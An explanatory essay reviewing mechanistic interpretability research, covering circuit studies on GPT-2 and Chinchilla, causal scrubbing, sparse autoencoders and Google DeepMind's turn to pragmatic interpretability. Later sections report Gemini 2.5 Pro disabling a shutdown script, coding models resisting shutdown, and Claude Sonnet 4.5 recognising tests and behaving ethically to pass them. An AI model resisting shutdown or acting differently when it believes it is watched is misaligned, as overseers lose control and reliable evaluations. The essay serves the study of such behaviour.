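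The prerequisite is also questionable, because a small network is not always easier to explain than a large one. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights, and researchers understand its algorithm much better. ARC's method for random networks improves with width, since averages over many neurons are more predictable. At any fixed depth, it is guaranteed to beat sampling once the network is wide enough. A network with more neurons than it needs might also learn something closer to ARC's tidy 22-neuron design than a 16-neuron network can. Large language models may not have spare neurons, though, if they represent as many features as the superposition hypothesis suggests.

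It may also matter that the network is recurrent. Recurrent networks use the same weights at every step, which is why ARC expects random ones to be much more difficult than ordinary layered networks. Most language models have different weights in each layer, although they also run in a loop when they generate text token by token.

The other objection is that ARC's standard is much stricter than the one most researchers use. Much of the field would count it as a success to find a formula that fits four neurons well, or a spiral that explains how the network finds its answer. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, either might be enough for some practical goals. Failing ARC's test is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers can understand a language model well enough to steer it or to notice a particular danger. It matters more to anyone who wants to rule out rare failures, because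 the unexplained part of the 432-parameter network produces its mistakes.

ARC's challenge comes closer to a stopping rule than most of the field's goals. It specifies a network, a measure and a threshold, so anyone can check whether a method has passed. But it has no budget or deadline, so no amount of failure would count as final. ARC treats its own analysis of individual neurons mainly as a warm-up. Its larger aim, which predates AlgZoo, is an algorithm that can produce estimates without a person having to understand each network. ARC calls this work ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability.

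## Circuits in language models: how much they explain and whether that is improving

AlgZoo's networks are far smaller than any useful language model. Other researchers try to explain real language models one behaviour at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters. They knew of no larger attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

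### The indirect-object circuit

The model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

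A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which runs the model on one sentence but replaces the signal from one head to a later component with the signal that head sends on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the score fell sharply, that connection mattered.

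| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before and where |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
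| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name-movers are switched off |

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads, the score surprisingly dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

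They then tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with their averages. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's score, a gap of 0.46. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness while leaving out parts the model can use.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but if researchers switch that copy off, the circuit fails while the model still works. A complete circuit should therefore behave like the model when researchers switch off any subset of the circuit's heads in both. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit stayed close to the model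 when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst subsets, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary parts. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original in some setting, so none was irrelevant, although some had very little effect.

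The account also leaves out the model's neuron layers. The model could still do the task without any single one of these layers except the first, but not when all the later ones were removed together. Wang and colleagues did not study what these layers contribute, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one about John instead gave 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

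Later work raised doubts about the scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness can change a great deal with seemingly insignificant details of how researchers switch components off. Wang and colleagues, for example, took their averages over sentences built from the same template, which preserved the grammar and removed only the names. Their circuit therefore didn't have to work out the sentence structure, and the 87% is its score on the rest of the task.

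*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits. Two of them approximated the model almost as well with 20% of their connections removed, so published circuits can be too large as well as incomplete.

### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and asked only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer. Smaller models can't do this. A 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, about chance level, compared with 68% for the full-size model.

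In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 neuron layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct answer letter on multiple-choice questions. When the activations of all 45 components were copied from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The tools for finding important components therefore worked on a very large model.

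Working out what the components represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues focused on a group of heads that attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They compressed the information these heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that this information represented a position in a list, such as "second item".

If so, the labels themselves should not matter. Replacing line breaks with semicolons made no significant difference, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed representation recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed not to contribute. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the representation partly encodes list position and is partly tied to the usual letters. They described the heads' operation in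 a few lines of pseudocode but warned that the variable names were only roughly right.

The study covers mainly the last stage of the circuit and describes such work as very labour-intensive. The months of work that Hendrycks and Hiscott point to produced only a partial account. That is weak evidence that no explanation exists, because a representation that is half general and half specific can still have a longer, less tidy description.

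### Causal scrubbing and the missing 10%

Lieberum and colleagues used a simplified version of causal scrubbing, a stricter way to test explanations. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation with another that should work just as well if the explanation is true. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

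Suppose someone claims that a model closes quotation marks in code using only one neuron, which records whether the opening mark was single or double. To test this on a double-quoted string, researchers replace the neuron's activation with its activation on another double-quoted string, and replace all other activations with those from randomly chosen inputs. If the claim is right, the model should close quotation marks as well as before.

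Say the model's loss is 0.10 when intact, 0.69 when it guesses between the two marks, and 0.16 after scrubbing. The share of loss recovered is then

(0.16 − 0.69) / (0.10 − 0.69) ≈ 0.90

Wang and colleagues replaced the other activations with their averages, which is a gentler test than replacing them with randomly chosen values. If an unexplained neuron varies between −3 and 3, setting it to its average of 0 removes its output, whereas a randomly chosen value restores the interference present in the real model.

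An explanation that recovers 90% of a whole language model's advantage over a crude baseline may still explain very little of the model. Much of that advantage comes from simple patterns, such as common words and basic grammar, which small models also learn. Later improvements in loss are small but take most of the training.

Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, a large model reaches 2.0, and no model can go below 1.7. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training computation cuts the excess over 1.7 by 30%. An explanation that recovers 90% of the model's improvement over guessing has a loss of 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.5. Reducing the excess from the explanation's 0.8 to the model's 0.3 would take about 2.75 tenfold increases in training computation.

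| Loss recovered | Loss of the explained version | Training computation an ordinary model would need for that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 0.2% of the large model's |
| 98% | 2.1 | 16% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 2.005 | 90% |

The explanation that recovers 90% performs like a model trained with a five-hundredth of the computation. These numbers are illustrative, but any curve with steeply diminishing returns gives a similar pattern. The same problem affects the approximation error of sparse autoencoders.

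### The 2023 debate over the standard

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this argument to Neel Nanda in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* They pointed out that, measured from a baseline model with its components knocked out, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 clever. Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at roughly 99%. He estimated that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check this.

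The field's results were far below that. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words inappropriately. A broad description of what the head does recovered 77% of its effect, but a more specific one recovered only 30% to 40%. For induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, the participants thought that replacing a head with code that did exactly this would recover perhaps 10% to 20%.

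Nanda doubted that useful work needs 99% and thought that explaining an important part of a behaviour might be enough. He expected models to consist of many simple rules that interact messily, which would make it extremely hard to account for every interaction. He also suggested that GPT-4's advantage might come from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could then study. Some of the lost performance, he said, may come from the test itself, because replacing activations puts a model into states it never normally reaches. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that the explanation might instead be wrong in an important way.

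They agreed on more than one would expect from the numbers. Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic if 99% were necessary. He was also fairly pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features, which he thought would need something like 99.9%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought it was reasonable to bet some resources on the field. The low scores were evidence that the field was a long way from its goal, but neither side took them as proof that the goal was out of reach.

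Nanda's other defence was that superposition might cause much of the mess, and that better tools might remove it. The sceptics accepted that this was coherent but said it needed its own argument, because researchers could no longer cite their results as a sign of promise while also blaming superposition for how poor those results were.

One proposal from the dialogue would have tested the disagreement directly. Researchers would choose a task that a large model can do and a small one can't, then look for a compact explanation that recovers 80% of the difference between the two models. Using the small model as the baseline would stop simple grammar from inflating the score. The sceptics expected any such attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either.

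A commenter argued that researchers should keep studying whatever an explanation leaves out until they have explained 99%. Another replied that people had tried this, and that existing methods reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. The resulting account would be accurate but would explain hardly anything, because it would be almost as complicated as the network.

### Models built to have simple circuits

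Two years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent tangled circuits from forming instead of untangling them afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

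The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced the removed parts with averages over ordinary training text. This makes the test harder than the one in the GPT-2 study, where the averages supplied the structure of the task.

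The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Some of this difference comes from measuring size by the number of connections. In a dense model, nearly all possible connections exist, so keeping a few more parts adds many connections. But the circuits were also small enough to read. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day studying each in detail.

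The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. For example, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two brackets give an average of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model can be expected to close the list with one bracket when it needs two.

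Gao and colleagues tested this, and the complete model made that mistake on long lists. They could also make it wrongly use two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Long lists also caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a related method.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and its parts were only partly interpretable. For harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

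The approach is still impractical for large models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They say it will be infeasible to use the method to explain a frontier model fully or to train an interpretable one. This claim is about the computation one method needs, which is high partly because chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently. They also raise the more general possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

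Success in explaining a model built to be interpretable is also weak evidence that other models can be explained. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They found the part of a sparse model that records which type of quotation mark opened a string, changed it, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. A similar change on a second task had a smaller effect. These experiments show that the two models share some information in usable form, but not that they compute their answers in the same way.

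The circuits also fail causal scrubbing. Activations that should be interchangeable often aren't, and in early experiments, replacing activations at random reduced the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages. Gao and colleagues defend using averages because this usually makes a circuit look worse, but they accept that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

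### Gao's case for progress

In December 2025, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disputed claims that the ambitious programme had failed. Gao compared his team's new circuits with the one in GPT-2 small, which had more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the neuron layers. His team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and under a stricter test.

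The drop from about 1,660 channels to six does not by itself show how much circuits have improved, because the two results differ in model, task and way of counting. Gao acknowledges in a footnote that his team built new models while Wang's explained an existing one, and he guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. Measuring the improvement would require using both methods to explain the same behaviour in the same ordinary model.

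Gao says that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing technique, so they use weaker ones. He sees this as a reason for optimism because it leaves a lot of room for measurable progress, but it is equally consistent with a field that will never score above zero. A metric that gives every method the same score can't show which is better, so evidence for a trend has to come from the weaker metrics, which Miller and colleagues found to be unreliable.

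Gao's next milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, a model as capable as the one OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes studying it will teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that neurons and connections picked at random from the current models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. An interpretable GPT-1 would have to overcome this, since the aim is to understand the whole model. Gao sets no deadline and acknowledges that full understanding may not be possible.

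One commenter on the essay called full human understanding unattainable because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold. The commenter argued that looking up details as needed would not help, since hidden structure elsewhere could overturn any answer. The commenter had once hoped for good approximate arguments instead, but lost confidence because of complications like GPT-2's backup and negative heads. Gao's milestone would only partly test this worry, because a small model might have far fewer such complications.

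*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up this work by examining single weights in Gao's coding model and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. This bears on Gao's concession about randomly chosen connections, though interpreting single weights is only a small step towards interpreting a whole model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share look high in any model whose weights are almost all zero. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) addresses a related problem, extracting circuits, by breaking weights into sparse parts. Anthropic's attribution graphs are a different approach, which sacrifices some rigour so that it can be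 applied to much larger models.

### Progressive or degenerating?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that people should judge a research programme by its direction as well as its present results. In his account, a programme's members refuse to give up a core of assumptions, and when a prediction fails they adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around that core instead. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after the event.

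Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Astronomers could not tell which assumption was right until they searched for the planets.

The core of circuit research is the assumption that trained networks contain mechanisms people can find and understand. The three main studies have tested it in different ways:

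| Study | Model | What the account covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 small | 26 attention heads, no neuron layers | Kept 87% of the score but failed the hardest completeness test |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2023 | Chinchilla | 45 components near the output | Found the components, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss with random letters |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | Small models built to be sparse | Single neurons and connections | Found small circuits that meet a loss target but fail causal scrubbing |

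The Chinchilla study looks like a step backwards by Lakatos's criterion. If the model's heads tracked list position, they should have worked with other labels too. When this prediction largely failed, the researchers added that the representation was partly tied to particular letters. This may well be true, but they did not use it to make and confirm a new prediction.

Superposition has a better record as an auxiliary hypothesis. If superposition tangles circuits, networks with less room for it should have simpler circuits. Gao and colleagues found that they do, even allowing for the bias in how they count connections. Their account of the bracket circuit then predicted an error nobody had been looking for, and the same error turned up in dense models. An earlier prediction, about sentences that would cause errors in GPT-2 small, also succeeded. A degenerating programme would be expected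 to produce few such predictions.

Lakatos also required each new version of a programme to keep the successes of the one before. Weight-sparse training hasn't yet met this condition, because nobody has used it to give a better account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name. The programme is progressive on small models built for the purpose, but there is too little evidence to say whether it is progressive on ordinary language models. The bridges are the most direct way to get more evidence. If a bridged sparse model explained a behaviour of a dense model and the explanation passed causal scrubbing, the case for progress would be much stronger. If researchers kept finding cleaner circuits only by choosing easier tasks or more specialised models, the programme would start to look like a degenerating one.

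Even a progressive programme may be too slow. The more specific account of Nanda's GPT-2 head left 65% of the head's effect unexplained. Starting from that level, reducing the unexplained share to 1% would take about 12 years if researchers halved it every two years, and about 30 if they halved it every five. No one has measured the actual rate, because successive studies have used different models and metrics.

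Lakatos did not say how long a programme may degenerate before people should abandon it, since some have recovered after long bad periods. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the criterion never requires anyone to stop. One supporter of ambitious interpretability came close to supplying a limit in a comment on Gao's essay, suggesting that a "promising" agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps plus a great deal of work by AI systems. If the ten years started with the work on weight-sparse transformers, a verdict would have to wait until 2035.

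## Google DeepMind's decision to stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering

Lakatos set no time limit on a struggling research programme, and Gao set none for his own. But in December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would judge its work by results on concrete tasks. The team had already cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that March, after a much simpler method outperformed them.

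### Detecting harmful requests

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mainly trying to reproduce a model's activations more accurately without using more dictionary items at once. It was hard to tell whether this improved understanding of the model, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, a task that is useful even to people with no interest in interpretability.

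DeepMind's researchers compared two kinds of detector for harmful prompts on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total marks the prompt as harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe does the same with a few items from the SAE's dictionary. The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a linear probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to a few items, such as "violence" or "danger", should have less opportunity to learn them.

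The training examples were harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and alterations that were absent from the probes' training data.

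The table compares linear probes' scores on the model's activations with their scores on an SAE's reconstruction of those activations. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the linear probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
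| Reconstruction by the original SAE | about 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Reconstruction by an SAE with extra training on chats | about 0.998 | about 0.96 |

On new kinds of prompts, the first probe puts about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the second about one in 20. The SAE's approximation error therefore contained information that the probe needed.

Probes that used only a few dictionary items also did worse. A probe with one item could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 5 to 20 items were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

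Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Alternatively, the SAE may have missed some concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and in hindsight the researchers were less sure that even an ideal SAE should have won.

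The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers had noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions because of an SAE feature that responded to question marks. They removed this difference before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn it either.

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have changed the team's direction. But other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and good results were rare. The team put basic SAE research aside "for the moment". It did not call SAEs useless, and it warned that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

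### The wider record of SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used one set of examples to choose the best of several ordinary methods and another set to score it. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. Choosing a method before seeing the final scores avoids giving SAEs credit for lucky wins.

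With plenty of data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but making them available slightly worsened the average result. The researchers then tried conditions where they thought SAEs should help: as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no examples, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training ones. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline. These results are good evidence about using SAEs as detectors, though they are not fully independent of the DeepMind team, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors.

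Google DeepMind's December announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cites a counterexample. Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs seemed better at detecting personal data, such as names and addresses, although they did worse on English-only text.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said that SAEs do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, but are quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. For example, a project that the team supervised used SAEs to study why models make up facts, and found features that respond to whether the model knows anything about a person or place. Adjusting these features could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

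### The error that remains

The announcement gives several technical reasons for thinking near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. One is that SAEs and similar tools leave a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away".

The year before, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had measured this error on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary items on one layer of the model. When they replaced that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure, but GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had pointed out this problem in 2023. This increase in loss came from replacing a single layer, and an explanation of the whole model would have to cover every layer.

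The OpenAI researchers fitted a formula for how the error changes with the size of the dictionary, n, and the number of items active at once. With 128 active items it works out to roughly

share of variance unexplained ≈ 2.14 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18

For 16 million items, this gives 0.05 + 0.18, or 23%. Making the dictionary 23 times as large would halve the first part, but no increase in its size would reduce the second. Allowing more active items lowers the second part, but halving it would take about 3,500 times as many, far beyond the range in which the formula holds. The researchers suggested that the activations might contain noise or other structures that SAEs are not designed to capture.

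In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the model's activations. This half shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn. The other half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active items stayed the same. New SAEs trained on this second half reproduced it less well and found items that were harder to interpret.

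These findings are strong evidence that making today's SAEs larger won't remove the error, but much weaker evidence about other methods. Engels and colleagues reduced the error that persists in larger SAEs by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network, so some of that error may come from treating each layer separately.

### Other obstacles and messy heuristics

The team also mentions superposition across layers. If a model spreads a feature over neurons in several layers, a tool that examines one layer at a time may detect only fragments of it.

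Self-repair makes experiments harder to interpret. When researchers switch off a component, other parts of the network may take over its function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. The component can then look less important than it is.

The behaviours that matter most have also changed, as models now write thousands of words of reasoning, use tools and respond to the results. Most circuit studies explain the choice of one token, while an agent's decision to disable a monitor might depend on something it wrote an hour earlier. Each token also involves some random sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different runs, and standard methods for tracing an output back through the network often fail. The team sees some progress on models built to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

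In Google DeepMind's view, networks seem to have some legible structure that determines the main features of their behaviour, along with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. Google DeepMind thinks partial understanding has worked better than complete understanding because researchers have succeeded in studying the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics.

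Suppose a network's performance comes from a long tail of a million heuristics, where the second contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Explaining the top 100 would account for 36% of the performance. Reaching 90% would take about 237,000 heuristics, and reaching 99% would take about 866,000. Progress would be quick at first, but most of the work would go into explaining the last few per cent of the performance.

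If this picture is right, a complete explanation exists but is probably too long for a person to hold in mind and too slow to find without a lot of automation. The evidence for the picture is limited. Tools that detect only simple structure would give the same impression even if the rest of the network also had an orderly explanation. The team says its decision does not depend on the picture.

### A stopping rule for projects

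Google DeepMind wants to judge all interpretability research, including ambitious research, by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Nobody knows how to tell from a lower but non-zero error what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do. Korznikov and colleagues later showed on artificial data that an SAE can explain about 71% of the variance and still miss more than 90% of the true features.

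The team's approach begins with a goal for future AI systems, such as preventing them from behaving differently in tests. Researchers then choose a proxy task they can try on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make them more confident of progress towards the real goal. They start with the simplest methods, including prompting and linear probes, and develop new ones only if those fail.

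The team followed this approach to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they did not analyse its internals. Another research group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

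Researchers can also explore without a proxy task for a limited time, and the team aims for two weeks. By then, they should have found a task that confirms their insight, which can be as simple as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. If they haven't, they should normally move on. Those who want to continue should set a time limit for the extension and extend only once.

This is a rule for when to stop a project, not for when to give up on the field. It has a budget and a rough test of success. A project that fails the test has not yet produced anything checkable, but the model may still have an explanation.

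The rule is also fairly flexible. The team allows more time for slow experiments and lets researchers spend another two weeks on a different approach to the same problem. In reply to critics, it describes the limit as a check-in, after which researchers may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress.

The choice of which models to study may hinder ambitious work more than the time limit does. The team doesn't consider toy models or tiny language models good places for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. Work like the modular addition study or AlgZoo would need an especially convincing link to a real goal.

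### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is a problem Anthropic met when testing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, had fallen to 0% on existing tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to make the model less aware that it was in a test. They took two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the activations:

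v = activations for the test prompt − activations for the real-user prompt

If the activations were (5, 2) and (1, 2), for example, v would be (4, 0). The researchers subtracted v from the model's activations as it ran, which pushed the activations away from "test" and towards "real user". The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The researchers did not need to know how the model recognised tests or how that recognition affected its choices. They could steer the model with a vector from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not improve on this vector, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

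The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests. It could also be lower, because the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour and cause the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Google DeepMind raises this second possibility but doesn't think it happened. A better understanding of the mechanism would help settle the question, so the example doesn't show that deeper understanding has no practical value.

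The work of Lindsey's team also only partly fits the DeepMind rule. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. In another project he supervised, on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt, researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. A strict two-week limit with one short extension might have ended that project. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, so other researchers should not assume they can work the same way.

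### A judgement about the next researcher

In its announcement, the Google DeepMind team argues that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks with modern models than on complete reverse-engineering. It writes that it "can't rule out" reaching full understanding with more time and investment, and it calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" that should continue. Asked whether it is just giving up, the team answers that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI safe.

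In a more dramatic earlier summary, Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2025, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". His reason was that the barriers were too great to overcome before companies deploy AI systems with human-level or greater ability. This is a claim about the time available, and it leaves open whether an explanation exists.

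The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the next two to five because it thinks very capable AI might arrive by then. As with Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice, someone could agree with the team's argument and still think that full understanding is possible but decades away.

The decision is some evidence about feasibility, since the team has worked on these methods for years and probably knows of unpublished failures. But anyone who has already taken the SAE results into account would count them twice by treating the team's reaction to them as further evidence. Gao had much the same evidence and published his defence of ambitious work four days after the announcement. The DeepMind team does not appear to have changed its position in 2026.

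### Objections to the pragmatic approach

One objection to the decision is that nobody can foresee the most important discoveries. A commenter on the announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025) made a similar argument with the story of Galileo, who improved the telescope in 1609 and showed the Venetian Senate its obvious military use in spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

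A reader replied to Bau that Galileo hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and added some of this background. The example still supports research without an immediate use, but Galileo did have a question in mind. He could also check what he saw within a few nights, so he might have passed a two-week test if it did not require a practical benefit.

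The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks such research already gets more than its share of effort because researchers enjoy it. It sees the difficulty as recognising which ideas deserve persistence. The successes of Newton and Galileo don't settle how to do this, because history mostly remembers the people whose curiosity paid off. The relevant comparison would include all the researchers who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

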